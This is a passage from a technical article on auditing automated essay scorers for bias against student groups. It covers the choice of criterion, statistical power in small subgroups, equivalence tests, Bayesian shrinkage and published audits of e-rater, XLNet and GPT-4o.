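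*Automated Essay Scoring in the Presence of Biased Ratings* (Amorim, Cançado and Veloso, 2018) provides evidence that the choice of raters can reverse a conclusion. The study used 1,840 essays by Brazilian high school students, each scored by one rater who also wrote a comment to justify the score. Amorim and colleagues measured subjective language in the comments, such as expressions of regret and intensifiers, and treated ratings with unusual comments as potentially biased. They then trained five kinds of model with and without these ratings.

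The most accurate model had a QWK of 0.446 with the ordinary raters. When the researchers removed the most suspect 30% of the training ratings, its QWK fell to 0.386. They also tested the model on 50 essays that had received similar scores from three expert linguists, who had unlimited time and were told to be impartial. On these essays, the same change raised QWK from 0.521 to 0.571. The other four models showed the same pattern. A developer with only the ordinary ratings would have concluded that removing the suspect ones made the models worse.

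The expert sample was small, and essays on which experts agree may be easier to score than most. The study did not compare groups of writers, and "bias" meant unusual language in a rater's comment, so the results do not show that the raters favored any group or that the models learned to.

In *Mitigating Gender and L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment*, Kwako (2023) used other parts of the test as the criterion. The study covered 15,000 English learners in grades 2–3 and 9–12 who had answered three speaking questions. Kwako matched them on their combined proficiency in listening, reading and writing, then compared the speaking scores of nine language groups with those of Spanish speakers. In grades 9–12, the average gap in human scores was 0.196 standard deviations, ignoring direction. The average gap was 0.025 larger in scores from a BERT model trained on the human scores.

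The increase was statistically significant but very small. Part of it could come from the unit of measurement, because the gaps are expressed in standard deviations of the scores. If the machine scores had a standard deviation 11% smaller than the human scores, an unchanged gap in points would account for the whole increase. The main finding is that the machine reproduced almost exactly the group differences in the human scores, so comparing the two sets of scores would have revealed very little.

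The differences in the human scores may not be due to rater bias. In grades 9–12, students from nearly all the other language groups scored higher in speaking than Spanish speakers who were equally proficient in the other skills. Random error in the matching is unlikely to explain this, because five of the nine groups had lower average proficiency than the Spanish speakers, and matching error would tend to make those groups look worse at speaking. Spanish speakers may have been weaker at speaking than at reading, or the raters may have scored them too harshly, and scores from the test's other sections cannot be used to tell which.

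BERT's only input was transcripts, so accents could not directly affect its scores. If raters had been penalizing accents, and the transcripts had contained no clue to a student's first language, the group differences should have shrunk. They did not, which suggests that the differences came from what the students said, or that their wording revealed enough about their first language for the model to reproduce the raters' penalty.

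On the longest question in grades 9–12, BERT gave the same score as the first rater for 70.7% of responses, compared with 69.4% for a second human rater, but the group differences in its scores were 0.032 standard deviations larger than those in the raters' scores. This was the only significant increase on a single question. *Using Item Response Theory to Measure Gender and Racial Bias* (Kwako, Wan and colleagues, 2022), an earlier pilot, found no significant group differences in either human or BERT scores. The pilot used one short question on which about three quarters of the young children got the top score, which left little room for differences to appear.

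### Checking scores against later writing

A result from another test or a later year can reveal a bias that the raters and the machine share, but an unreliable essay score can hide that bias. Suppose that each point of writing skill raises a later result by 0.5, the machine score has a reliability of 0.7 as a measure of that skill, and the focal group's average skill is one point lower. If the machine scored both groups' essays without bias, random error alone would make its scores overpredict the focal group's later results by 0.15. If it instead took 0.2 points off every focal essay, its scores would still overpredict those results by 0.08. Under Cleary's test, the machine would appear to favor the focal group even though it scores that group's essays too low.

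Correcting for reliability would reveal an underprediction of 0.10, the effect of the penalty. To estimate that reliability, the auditor needs several essays from each student. The same student might write much better on another day or topic, and a second rating of the same essay would not measure that variation.

A single short piece of writing can be a poor guide to a student's skill. *Evaluating validity and bias for hand-calculated and automated written expression curriculum-based measurement* (Matta, Mercer and Keller-Margulis, 2022) followed 609 Texas students who had written five three-minute stories in one school year, when they were in grades 2 to 5. A free program called writeAlizer, trained on human judgments of writing quality, scored the stories. For students who took the state writing test in the same year, one version's score for a single story correlated at 0.47 with the test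 result, while the average over five stories correlated at 0.64. For students who took the test five years later, the five-story average still correlated at 0.54.

Matta and colleagues then ran the regression test and found no significant intercept or slope differences between Hispanic and African American students in the automated scores. They could not include White or Asian students, who made up about 6% and 3% of the sample. If writeAlizer scored Hispanic and African American students too low by the same amount, this comparison would show no difference, so it cannot establish that the program scores either group the same way it scores White students.

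The groups they did compare were also small, with 79 Hispanic and 54 African American fourth-graders in the same-year analysis. With a correlation of 0.64, a gap between their regression lines would have had to be at least about 0.27 standard deviations of the state test score to be statistically significant. When matching students to later records, the researchers could not link 113 of the original 722 to state test results. The state test also includes essays scored by human raters, so it is only partly independent of raters' habits.

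A follow-up study by the same group, Matta, Mercer and Keller-Margulis (2023), shows how much the result can depend on the criterion. They used writeAlizer to score the state test compositions of 421 students in grades 4 and 7. Among students with the same automated score in grade 4, racial and ethnic groups differed significantly in their overall test results three years later, but not in their essay results. The researchers suspected that the multiple-choice questions on revising and editing measured something other than writing skill. Another possibility is that the groups differed in real editing skills that the grade 4 essay did not capture. Essay results may also contain more random error than the total score, which would make a gap of the same size harder to detect.

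*Validity of automated essay scores for elementary-age English language learners* (2024) compared how well human scores and automated scores from MI Write, a commercial scorer, predicted the same outside test results for 2,829 students in grades 3–5. For English learners, the automated scores predicted results about as well as the human scores did, both on a state writing test and on a writing test designed for English learners. But both kinds of score were more weakly related to state test results for English learners than for other students.

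The study concludes that MI Write reproduced biases in human scoring. Its result shows that the machine and the raters had the same limitation, but not that the raters were biased. The relationship between essay scores and state test scores would also be weaker for English learners if their essay scores contained proportionally more random error, or if many of these students scored near the bottom of the state test.

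### When a model never learned from human scores

A prompted language model is not built to copy a particular program's raters, so its disagreements with them are more informative, because either could be wrong. If the model gives focal writers 0.2 points more than the raters do, its scores may be too high, or the raters may have a bias against those writers that the model lacks. Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, found that prompted models and a traditional scorer both differed from human raters on English learners' essays. That comparison alone cannot show which scores were fairer. Agreement would not show that the scores were fair either, since a language model may have learned similar prejudices from its training text.

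For programs without any human ratings, Casabianca and colleagues, in their paper on generative AI, suggest testing the model's scores for differential item functioning. This method has the same weakness as Kwako's design, because students with equal reading scores may not write equally well. They also suggest using subject experts, whose scores they consider closer to true scores than those of a large pool of raters with uneven skills.

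Their own data show the risk of relying on one ordinary rating. They compared e-rater, ETS's feature-based scorer, with GPT-4, which was given the rubric but not trained on human scores. On 246 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants, e-rater had a QWK of 0.60 with the human ratings and GPT-4 had 0.55. On the subset of essays with a second human rating, GPT-4's scores correlated 0.79 with that rating, while e-rater's correlated about as well as the human raters' did with each other (0.70). Which scorer did better depended on the rating, the measure and the essays used. Replacing GPT-4, now an old model, with a newer one would not make the human ratings more reliable.

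The right criterion also depends on what the scores are for. A program that replaces its raters with a model partway through a school year needs the new scores to mean the same as the old ones, so it should compare the model with those raters. A new test has no earlier scores to match, so its developers could have experts score a sample that includes enough essays from each group, without telling them who wrote each essay or what score the model gave it. The developers could then check the experts' scores and the model's scores against other evidence of the students' writing.

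### Whether human ratings define good writing

The first argument for using human ratings as the criterion is that writing is meant to communicate with readers, so its quality cannot be measured wholly independently of their judgment. Testing programs also write their questions and rubrics for human raters, who judge the same essay that the machine scores. Course grades depend on attendance, choice of course and much else, so a machine that predicted grades better than the raters did might do so by measuring something other than writing.

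The objection to defining essay quality as the average human rating is that raters could then never be biased as a group. The definition would also change whenever the program hired different raters or trained them differently. Testing programs treat human ratings as fallible. They correct raters who depart from the rubric, and ETS expects evidence that the ratings are sound before a developer trains a machine on them. That evidence includes whether ratings on one task predict performance on others, whether they relate to other indicators of skill, and whether these relationships hold across important groups.

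It is more reasonable to treat the rubric as the definition and the ratings as fallible evidence of how well an essay meets it. Comparing machine scores with human ratings can then show whether a machine could replace the raters without changing the scores that groups receive. Machine A could, but to show that it was fair, the testing program would also need evidence that its raters had treated the groups fairly.

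## Testing small subgroups

A group's average error can differ from zero by chance, and in a small group the difference can be large. WestEd advises testing programs to check each student group separately, for example against the usual threshold of 0.10 for the standardized mean difference (SMD). This threshold is the same for every group size, so it produces many false alarms in small groups.

### How often a fair scorer looks unfair

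Suppose that human and machine scores have the same standard deviation σ within a group and correlate at *r*. The difference between the two scores of one essay then has a variance of

σ² + σ² − 2*r*σ² = 2(1 − *r*)σ².

Averaging over *n* essays divides this variance by *n*, and the SMD divides the average by σ. The standard error of the SMD is therefore about

√(2(1 − *r*)/*n*).

With a correlation of 0.8 and 50 essays, the standard error of the SMD is 0.09. A fair scorer, with a true SMD of zero, will exceed the 0.10 threshold in either direction about 26% of the time. An auditor who checks ten independent groups of this size will wrongly flag at least one about 95% of the time.

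| Essays in the group | Standard error | Chance of a false flag | Chance of at least one false flag in ten groups | Chance of a significant result if the true SMD is 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.126 | 43% | over 99% | 12% |
| 50 | 0.089 | 26% | 95% | 20% |
| 100 | 0.063 | 11% | 70% | 35% |
| 200 | 0.045 | 2.5% | 23% | 61% |
| 314 | 0.036 | 0.5% | 5% | 80% |

The last column is the *power* of a significance test at the 5% level, the chance that it detects a real difference. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which takes about 314 essays here. It would take 471 if the scores correlated at only 0.7, and 157 if they correlated at 0.9. The fixed threshold is no better at detecting this difference, because if the true SMD is exactly 0.10, about half of all samples will fall below the threshold, however large the group is.

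Auditors can reduce false flags by testing each of the ten groups at the 0.5% level instead of the 5% level. But power with 314 essays then drops from 80% to 50%, and restoring it to 80% takes about 533 essays. The chance of at least one false flag is somewhat lower than the table suggests because real groups overlap. For example, a student can be both a girl and an English learner.

Comparisons of yes-or-no outcomes need even more data. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of medical risk models, compared how often the models identified patients who later had the predicted outcome, which is the comparison in Cole's rule. A true difference of 5 percentage points between two groups would be significant only 9% of the time with 500 patients per group, and 73% of the time with 8,000. None of the 78 subgroups had 8,000 patients, and the median subgroup had 308. An essay audit that compared how often good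 writers pass would also need large groups.

### Slope differences and unequal groups

An intercept difference affects every essay in a group, so every essay provides information about it. A slope difference appears only as a change in the gap between low and high scores, so most of the information comes from essays far from the average. The standard error of a group's slope is about

(standard deviation of the scatter around the line) / (√*n* × standard deviation of the predictor).

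Suppose a machine scores a group's average writers fairly but scores its best writers, two standard deviations above the average, 0.10 too low. The slope difference is then 0.05 per standard deviation. Detecting it takes about four times as many essays as detecting a gap of 0.10 at every score. If the group's scores also have half the usual spread, the required number quadruples again.

In their 2010 simulation of employment tests, Aguinis and colleagues compared how often the usual statistical tests detect intercept and slope differences. In conditions typical of mental ability tests, with an average of 533 people per sample, they built in an intercept difference and a slope difference that each explained 4% of the variance in job performance. The statistical tests found the intercept difference 93% of the time and the slope difference 39% of the time. These rates exaggerate the advantage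 of the intercept test because selecting applicants by test score made some of the slope difference look like an intercept difference. The estimated intercept effects were on average 40% too large.

Unequal group sizes reduce power further, because the precision of a comparison depends mostly on the smaller group. With similar scatter in both groups, a comparison is as precise as one between two groups that each have

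2 / (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

members, the harmonic mean of the two sizes. In the employment study with 17,020 White and 1,212 Black workers, this comes to about 2,260 workers in each group. For an audit of 1,000 essays, an even split gives 500, but a split of 950 and 50 gives only 95. Even with an unlimited supply of reference essays, 50 focal essays could never be worth more than 100 in each group.

Large samples reduce chance error, but they do not correct a biased comparison. Aguinis and colleagues considered an unbiased test with a reliability of 0.80, where a fifth of the sample belonged to a minority group that scored one standard deviation lower on average. Random error in the scores would produce a significant intercept difference 12% of the time with 250 people and 46% with 1,500. An auditor who compares essays with equal human scores has the same problem, so correcting for rater error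 becomes more important as the sample grows.

### Why "not significant" does not mean fair

If an auditor finds no significant difference in a group of 50 essays, the scoring system may be fair, or the test may have missed a real difference. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) illustrates this with a gap of 0.15 that the researchers built into simulated data. Their method confirmed the gap in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members and about 95% when it had 120. They recommend calling a group "unresolved" when the data cannot confirm a gap, and publishing the raw gap, its confidence interval, the group's size and the smallest gap the audit could have detected.

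A confidence interval shows the uncertainty. If the SMD is 0.05 in a group of 50, for example, the 95% interval runs from −0.13 to 0.23, so the machine may be scoring the group much too high, fairly, or too low.

The usual formula makes the interval too narrow in very small groups because it treats the standard deviation as known, although the auditor estimates it from a few essays. With normally distributed errors, a nominal 95% interval covers the true value about 92% of the time with 10 essays and 88% with 5. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), a study of medical models, found serious errors of this kind for a different measure, but closer agreement when groups had about 200 people or more. The auditor can use the *t* distribution, which allows for the extra uncertainty, or estimate one standard deviation from all groups together.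 Pooling assumes that the machine is equally precise for every group, which the auditor may not know.

An *equivalence test* starts from the assumption that the gap is too large to accept, and evidence is needed to show that it is not. In a significance test, by contrast, the starting assumption is that the machine is fair, and evidence is needed to show that it is unfair. Drug regulators use equivalence tests to decide whether a generic drug acts like the original.

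The auditor first chooses the largest acceptable gap, such as an SMD of 0.10 in either direction. The machine passes for a group if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.10 and 0.10. (Using a 90% interval gives a 5% chance of passing a machine whose true gap is exactly at the limit.)

With a correlation of 0.8, no machine can pass in a group of 50 essays, because the interval extends 0.15 on each side of the estimate. Passing becomes possible at about 109 essays, but only if the observed SMD is almost exactly zero. A perfectly fair machine needs about 343 essays for an 80% chance of passing. A machine with a true SMD of 0.05, which is within the limit, needs about 990 for the same chance.

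In a large group, an automated scorer can pass the test despite a statistically significant gap. With 2,000 essays and an SMD of 0.05, for example, the 90% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.07, which excludes zero.

One argument for equivalence tests is that they give developers a reason to collect more data, whereas a developer who only has to avoid a significant difference is better off with little. But a group with only 60 students may never provide enough evidence to demonstrate fairness, so a program that required every group to pass might have to use human raters for some students indefinitely. The auditor also has to justify the limit, because it is tempting to raise it to get a pass. A change from 0.10 to 0.15 cuts the number of essays needed for a fair machine to pass from 343 to about 152.

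### Getting more evidence about a small group

The simplest remedy is to have humans score more of the group's essays. Random samples contain few essays from small groups, even in very large programs. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a report on the state's reading and writing tests, the hybrid system scored 9,690,388 responses to 24 questions, and the program sent a random sample of about 10% to human raters. If the responses were spread evenly across the questions, each question had about 40,000 human scores from the random sample. A group that makes up one student in a thousand would have about 40 of those scores per question.

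To get 314, the program could *oversample* the group by sending almost four fifths of its responses to raters instead of a tenth. The program must know who belongs to the group before choosing the responses, choose at random within the group, and give the extra responses less weight when it calculates accuracy for all students. Texas raters also scored responses that the machine had scored with low confidence, but these are unusually hard to score and would distort the audit. The program used part of the random sample to retrain the machine, so an auditor should leave those responses out too.

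(Oversampling a group in the training data is a different matter. Zhang, Johnson and Ruan (2024), in *Investigating Sampling Impacts on an LLM-Based AI Scoring Approach*, found that equal numbers of responses from each racial group neither improved nor worsened fairness overall.)

When a program has no more essays from a group, it can get a second human rating of each one it has. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, the difference between machine and human scores has a variance of 0.40. If rater error contributes 0.30 of that 0.40, averaging two ratings reduces the variance to 0.25, and detecting an SMD of 0.10 takes about 196 essays instead of 314. Rating 196 essays twice takes 392 ratings, so rating new essays once is more efficient if more are available.

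Auditors can also combine several prompts. Fifty essays on each of six prompts, all by different students, reduce the standard error from 0.089 to 0.037. The gain is smaller if the same 50 students write all six essays, because a machine that scores a student too high or too low because of their style on one prompt may do the same on the others. If a student's errors on different prompts have a correlation of 0.3, the 300 essays give about as much precision as 120 essays from different students.

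Treating multiple recordings from the same speaker as independent can change a conclusion. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, 2024) reanalyzed the errors of five speech recognition systems on 4,282 recordings of 105 speakers. They tested whether combinations of race and gender affected error rates beyond the separate effects of each characteristic. They found significant extra effects when they treated the recordings as independent, but no evidence of them when they first averaged the results for each speaker.

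Combining prompts also assumes that the machine has a similar gap on each of them. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate BERT model for each of 13 science questions. On one question, the models scored Asian students noticeably too low, and averaging all 13 would have diluted this gap. However, the gap may have been due to chance. The test set for that question had 91 responses from Asian students, and no gap in the study exceeded 0.2 standard deviations. If machine and human scores have a correlation of 0.8, chance would produce a gap of 0.2 in a group of 91 about once in 400 comparisons. The study made 52 comparisons for each training method, so a fair set of models would produce such a gap in about one study in eight. All three training methods scored Asian students too low on this question, but they were tested on the same 91 responses and human ratings, so their agreement is not independent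 confirmation.

Combining years also assumes that the scoring model stays the same. Texas retrains the model for each question on responses from the current test and usually releases the questions after using them. Last year's gaps therefore come from a different model, usually scoring answers to different questions.

### Borrowing information from other groups

Bayesian methods combine a group's data with a *prior*, an expectation about the size of its gap. In the early 1970s, Melvin Novick and colleagues applied this idea to colleges with too few students to estimate a reliable equation for predicting grades. They estimated many colleges' equations together, which pulled each equation toward the average, and pulled it further if the college had less data.

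An *empirical* Bayesian method estimates the prior from the groups themselves. If the groups' true gaps have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of τ, and one group has an observed gap of *Z* with a standard error of *s*, the estimate for that group is

μ + *w*(*Z* − μ), where *w* = τ² / (τ² + *s*²).

The weight *w* is close to 1 for a large group, so its estimate hardly moves. For a small group *w* is close to 0, and the estimate moves most of the way to the average. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*. (It is separate from the shrinkage of a machine's individual scores toward the average.)

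Suppose an auditor checks ten groups of 50 essays each. The machine is fair to nine of them, but the tenth group writes in a dialect that the machine handles badly, and its true SMD is −0.20. The ten true gaps have a mean of −0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.06. Suppose also that the auditor estimates both numbers correctly and observes an SMD of exactly −0.20 in the tenth group. The squared standard error is 0.008, so

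*w* = 0.0036 / (0.0036 + 0.008) = 0.31,

and the estimate is −0.02 + 0.31 × (−0.18), or about −0.08. This is within the 0.10 threshold, and the auditor would approve the machine for a group that it scores a fifth of a standard deviation too low.

The next table shows how often the auditor would flag a group when its estimate is beyond 0.10, for different group sizes.

| Essays per group | Weight on the group's own data | Tenth group, raw SMD | Tenth group, after shrinkage | Each fair group, raw SMD | Each fair group, after shrinkage |
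|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.18 | 79% | 2% | 43% | under 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.31 | 87% | 19% | 26% | 0.1% |
| 200 | 0.64 | 99% | 89% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Shrinkage almost eliminates false flags, but with 50 essays per group it also misses the one real problem about four times in five. It reduces the average squared error across the ten groups by about 70%, but doubles the squared error for the tenth group, which has the real problem. Researchers who report only the average error would therefore recommend shrinkage without revealing the harm to that group.

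The formula gives the best estimates when the true gaps follow a normal distribution. In the example, nine of the ten gaps are identical and the tenth is far from them, so the nine are a poor guide to the tenth. An auditor can report the raw estimate alongside the shrunken one, use a prior that allows for occasional extreme groups, or shrink a group toward others whose writing is similar.

An auditor can also limit the damage by deciding how bad each kind of mistake would be. In the example, the tenth group's gap is estimated at −0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the probability that the machine scores the group more than 0.10 too low is about 31%. If the auditor considers missing such a gap three times as bad as raising a false alarm, any group with a probability above 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, is flagged. This rule flags the tenth group even though its estimate is within the threshold.

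With 50 essays per group, this rule would flag the tenth group about 63% of the time and each fair group about 3% of the time. This is equivalent to raising the threshold for a negative raw SMD from 0.10 to about 0.17. With 500 essays, the equivalent threshold would be just under 0.10. The Bayesian calculation thus adjusts the threshold to group size, unlike a fixed flag.

Testing specialists have used such rules, called loss functions, to find biased test questions. *Using Loss Functions for DIF Detection* reports that an empirical Bayesian rule performed better than the commonly used classification, especially in small samples, under reasonable assumptions about how serious each error is. For automated scoring, *An Empirical Bayesian Approach for Testing the Fairness of Automated Scoring* (2025) combines empirical Bayes with loss functions in a fairness test and finds that it is more robust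 to small samples than traditional tests. An auditor who uses this test still has to choose the losses, and should find out how it performs when one group is very different from the rest.

Some Bayesian methods do not borrow from other groups. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses ordinary confidence intervals for large groups and Bayesian intervals with a flat prior for small ones. A flat prior treats all possible values as equally likely in advance, so it cannot hide an unusual group by pulling its estimate toward the others. It also adds no information, so the intervals for small groups remain wide.

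### Intersecting groups

A machine can be fair on average to Black students and to English learners but unfair to Black English learners. Checking such combinations quickly produces very small groups. Herlihy and colleagues, for example, divided 5,000 hospital patients by race, gender and four age bands. Eight of the 32 combinations had fewer than 10 patients, and only 6 patients were Hispanic women over 80.

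Their structured regression estimates all the combinations together. The estimate for a combination is the sum of an overall average and separate effects for each of its characteristics, plus an extra effect for that particular combination. It can also include other variables that might explain a difference, such as the length of a recording. The method chooses the effects that minimize

Σ (estimate − observed value)² / *s*² + λ Σ |effect|,

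where the first sum is over the combinations, *s* is the standard error of each observed value and the second sum is over the effects. The number λ sets the penalty for large effects. With λ at zero, the estimates are just the observed values. With a very large λ, every combination gets the same estimate. Herlihy and colleagues choose λ by testing how well the model predicts data left out of the fitting.

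In an essay audit, the method could use all English learners to estimate one effect and all Black students to estimate another. If the machine scores English learners 0.06 too low and Black students 0.05 too low, the starting estimate for Black English learners is −0.11, even if the sample has only a few of them. The estimate moves away from −0.11 only if the data for Black English learners differ from it enough to outweigh the penalty.

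On the hospital data, the method was much more accurate than estimating each group separately, particularly for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still covered the true values about as often as they should. Getting a 20% reduction from more data alone would require about 56% more patients. Simpler shrinkage methods were similarly accurate, so most of the gain probably comes from shrinkage itself. The researchers tested the method only on hospital and speech recognition data and recommend checking it again before using it elsewhere.

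As in the earlier shrinkage example, if the machine is unfair only to one small combination, the penalty can remove most of that effect from the estimate. Testing for the extra effect separately takes a lot of data, because it is a difference between differences. With a correlation of 0.8, detecting an extra gap of 0.10 for Black English learners takes about 1,256 essays from each of the four combinations of Black or not and English learner or not. An auditor who finds no significant extra effect has usually learned little about whether there is one. Herlihy and colleagues conclude the same about one of their hospital measures, where the wide intervals showed that the samples were too small, not that the groups were treated equally.

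### Broad categories and missing data

Auditors often merge small groups. In the science tests that Zhang and colleagues studied, five groups each made up less than 4% of the test-takers: Black students, American Indian students, Pacific Islander students, students of two or more races, and students listed as "other". The researchers combined them into one group, which had 101 to 140 responses per question in the test set.

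The average for a merged group may not describe any of its members. If a merged group contains 30 students from each of four backgrounds, and the machine scores one background 0.20 standard deviations too low and the others fairly, the merged SMD is −0.05. If it also scores another background 0.20 too high, the merged SMD is zero. Familiar categories can also hide differences. "Asian" and "English learner" both include students with many first languages, and a machine may score speakers of some languages more accurately than others.

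Narrow categories are worth recording even when they contain few test takers, because later audits can add new data to each one. A program can publish the categories' sizes and raw gaps where privacy allows, and combine categories only in the analysis.

Some data sets, including the ASAP essays used in many comparisons of essay scorers, have no demographic data. *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (2026) notes that researchers therefore cannot test subgroup fairness on the ASAP essays. High accuracy on them is no evidence that a scorer treats groups alike.

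Incomplete data on group membership can mislead an auditor if the students who withhold their group differ from those who report it. Suppose that 60 of a group's 100 students report their group, and the machine scores them fairly but scores the other 40 students 0.20 too low. The audit will find no gap, although the machine scores the whole group 0.08 too low on average.

An auditor might try to infer missing group labels from names, neighborhoods or the essays themselves. Labeling errors can hide part of a gap. If a fifth of the students labeled as focal belong to a fairly scored reference group, a true gap of 0.10 will appear as 0.08. Inferring group from the essay can also exaggerate the gap, because the students easiest to identify may be those who use the most dialect features, and a machine that penalizes those features will penalize these students more than the rest of their group.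 Herlihy and colleagues also warn that inferring sensitive characteristics can put members of marginalized groups at risk.

No statistical method will give a precise answer for a group of a dozen students. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends examining how the system makes its decisions, including which features it uses and how they relate to group membership. In an essay audit, experts could score all twelve essays without seeing the machine's scores, then look for features of the writing that might explain any large disagreements. If the machine has marked several students down for the same dialect feature, the feature is worth investigating, even though twelve essays are too few to establish the size of the gap.

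## What audits of essay scorers have found

Auditors have found differences between groups in the scores given by feature-based scorers, trained neural networks and prompted language models, but their findings conflict on which groups benefit. For example, some scorers give writers from East Asian backgrounds higher scores than human raters do, while others give them lower scores. The findings conflict partly because the scorers differ and partly because the auditors made different comparisons.

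### E-rater and memorized paragraphs

In 2012, Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali compared human scores with those of e-rater, ETS's feature-based scorer, for test takers from different countries. On TOEFL essays, e-rater tended to give higher scores than human raters did to writers from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong, according to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet. One suggested reason is that some of these writers had memorized well-structured paragraphs, and e-rater apparently did not detect that the essays were off topic, which human raters easily noticed.

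If that explanation is right, the human raters were more accurate, because a memorized paragraph is poor evidence that someone can write. ETS combines e-rater's scores with human scores on real exams and uses e-rater by itself only for practice tests.

### Neural networks trained on human scores

In *A Fairness Evaluation of Automated Methods for Scoring Text Evidence Usage in Writing*, Litman, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared three automated scorers of how well upper elementary students used evidence from a text: a feature-based scorer, a neural network and a hybrid of the two. They tested for differences between student groups in accuracy (OSA), in average error (OSD) and in automated scores among students with the same human score (CSD). The scorers showed different biases, involving gender, race and socioeconomic status. African American students were the only racial group large enough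 to test. Since the human raters and the measures were the same for all three scorers, the differences between their biases must come from the scorers themselves or from chance.

A larger audit used PERSUADE, a public collection of about 25,000 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. In *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, Kwako and Ormerod (2024) trained XLNet, a relative of BERT that can read longer texts, and tested it on 10,356 essays, where its QWK with the human scores was 0.864. They then compared students whose essays had the same human score, the comparison CSD is based on.

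The next table gives their results in standard deviations, along with the difference between the groups' average human scores on the six-point scale. The last column estimates what random rater error alone would produce with a fair scorer. Two raters' scores for the same essay had a QWK of 0.745, so the average of two ratings would have a reliability of about 0.85. At equal human scores, a fair scorer would then show about 15% of the human gap. (This assumes that the published score behaves like an average of two ratings and has a standard deviation of about one point.)

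| Comparison | Gap in average human scores | XLNet gap at equal human scores | Expected from rater error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female minus male | +0.23 | +0.06 | +0.03 |
| Black minus White | −0.30 | −0.07 | −0.04 |
| Hispanic minus White | −0.34 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Asian minus White | −0.05 | +0.07 | −0.01 |
| Economically disadvantaged minus others | −0.67 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| English learners minus others | −0.66 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
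| Students with disabilities minus others | −0.61 | −0.07 | −0.09 |

Only the differences for female students and for Black students were statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Kwako and Ormerod concluded that XLNet had slightly magnified the gaps in the human scores. Rater error could account for about half of the difference for female students and for Black students, and for nearly all of the larger differences for English learners and economically disadvantaged students. That would leave roughly 0.03 standard deviations for female and Black students. This is very little, but it could still change some results in a statewide exam. The small advantage for Asian students is harder to explain by rater error.

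The researchers also tested whether the features XLNet used for scoring could predict a student's group. In most cases the features predicted it only weakly, but on one topic, distance learning, they identified English learners well (kappa = 0.75). On this topic, XLNet also scored English learners 0.28 standard deviations lower than other students with the same human score, though the difference was not significant after the correction (standard error = 0.10). Even a clear link between these two results would not show that XLNet used group information to lower anyone's score, because the same features can indicate both that a student is learning English and that an essay is weaker.

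*Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* reports far larger gaps on PERSUADE essays. It compared GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, with gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees, trained here on hand-crafted features. The fairness test was equalized odds at each score point. For example, among essays that humans scored 4, the machine should give a 4 equally often in every group. On the topic "Seeking multiple opinions", gradient boosting had gaps of 0.75 for English learners at a score of 4 and 0.91 for race at a score of 5. GPT-4o-mini's gaps there were smaller, up to 0.40 for English learners.

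These extreme figures probably rest on very few essays. The study used the collection's own split into training and test essays. Kwako and Ormerod, who used the same split, counted only seven test essays on this topic. With so few, one essay can change a group's rate from zero to one. On the other topics, gradient boosting's gap for economically disadvantaged students never exceeded 0.23. The study gives no confidence intervals, so even the moderate gaps are hard to interpret, especially at the rare scores of 1 and 6.

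In this literature, "fairness" can also mean fairness between essay topics. Debelak and Ziegler (2026), in *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, compared the accuracy of DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, across the topics of the ASAP essays and found signs of unfairness. Such unfairness matters if students write on different topics, but the comparison does not show whether the scores are fair to different groups of students.

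### GPT-4o, Asian American writers and harshness to everyone

Matthew Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS asked GPT-4o to score 13,121 PERSUADE essays by students in grades 8 to 12. The prompt included the human raters' scoring guide but no scored examples. According to The Hechinger Report's account of their 2024 draft, GPT-4o gave an average score of 2.8, compared with 3.7 from the human raters. GPT-4o scored White, Black and Hispanic students about 0.9 points lower than the raters did. It scored Asian American students about 1.1 points lower, with an average of 3.2 compared with the raters' 4.3.

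Most of this is harshness toward all students. A school could remove it by adding 0.9 to every score, which would not change any student's rank. The correction would leave about 0.2 points of extra harshness toward Asian American students, which is the possible bias. Chance is unlikely to explain it. If Asian American students wrote the same share of these essays as of the whole collection, they wrote nearly 900, enough to make the standard error less than 0.04.

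A compressed scale could produce the same pattern, though. The raters gave 732 essays the top score of 6, and GPT-4o gave it to three. Asian American students averaged 0.6 points above everyone else on the human scores. If GPT-4o's scores rose by only two thirds of a point for each point of human score, whoever the writer was, these students would lose an average of 0.2 points more than everyone else. Equally strong writers of other backgrounds would lose just as much.

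Compression does not explain all of the results, because it should also help groups with low averages. In the full PERSUADE collection, Black and Hispanic students average about 0.3 points below White students, so they should have lost about 0.1 points less, but the reported losses were about the same. Either rounding hides the difference, or GPT-4o scored Black and Hispanic students somewhat lower than White students whose essays were equally good. Comparing essays with equal true scores could show which explanation is right. Johnson and Zhang said that they did not know why the extra penalty occurred, and thought it too large to ignore.

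Better instructions may reduce the problem. Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, tested GPT-4o on about 5,200 essays from ASAP 2.0, a newer collection with demographic data that their organization, the Learning Agency, helped build. Their prompt gave the model a sample essay for each score and the percentage of essays that receive that score. GPT-4o's average score was now 3.10, and its average for each demographic group was close to the human average. For Asian and Pacific Islander students, the two averages did not differ significantly.

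The model still gave no essay a 6 and put too many in the middle of the scale, so a strong writer could lose points even though the averages matched. The essays and the prompt both changed, so it is unclear whether the examples removed the extra penalty for Asian American students.

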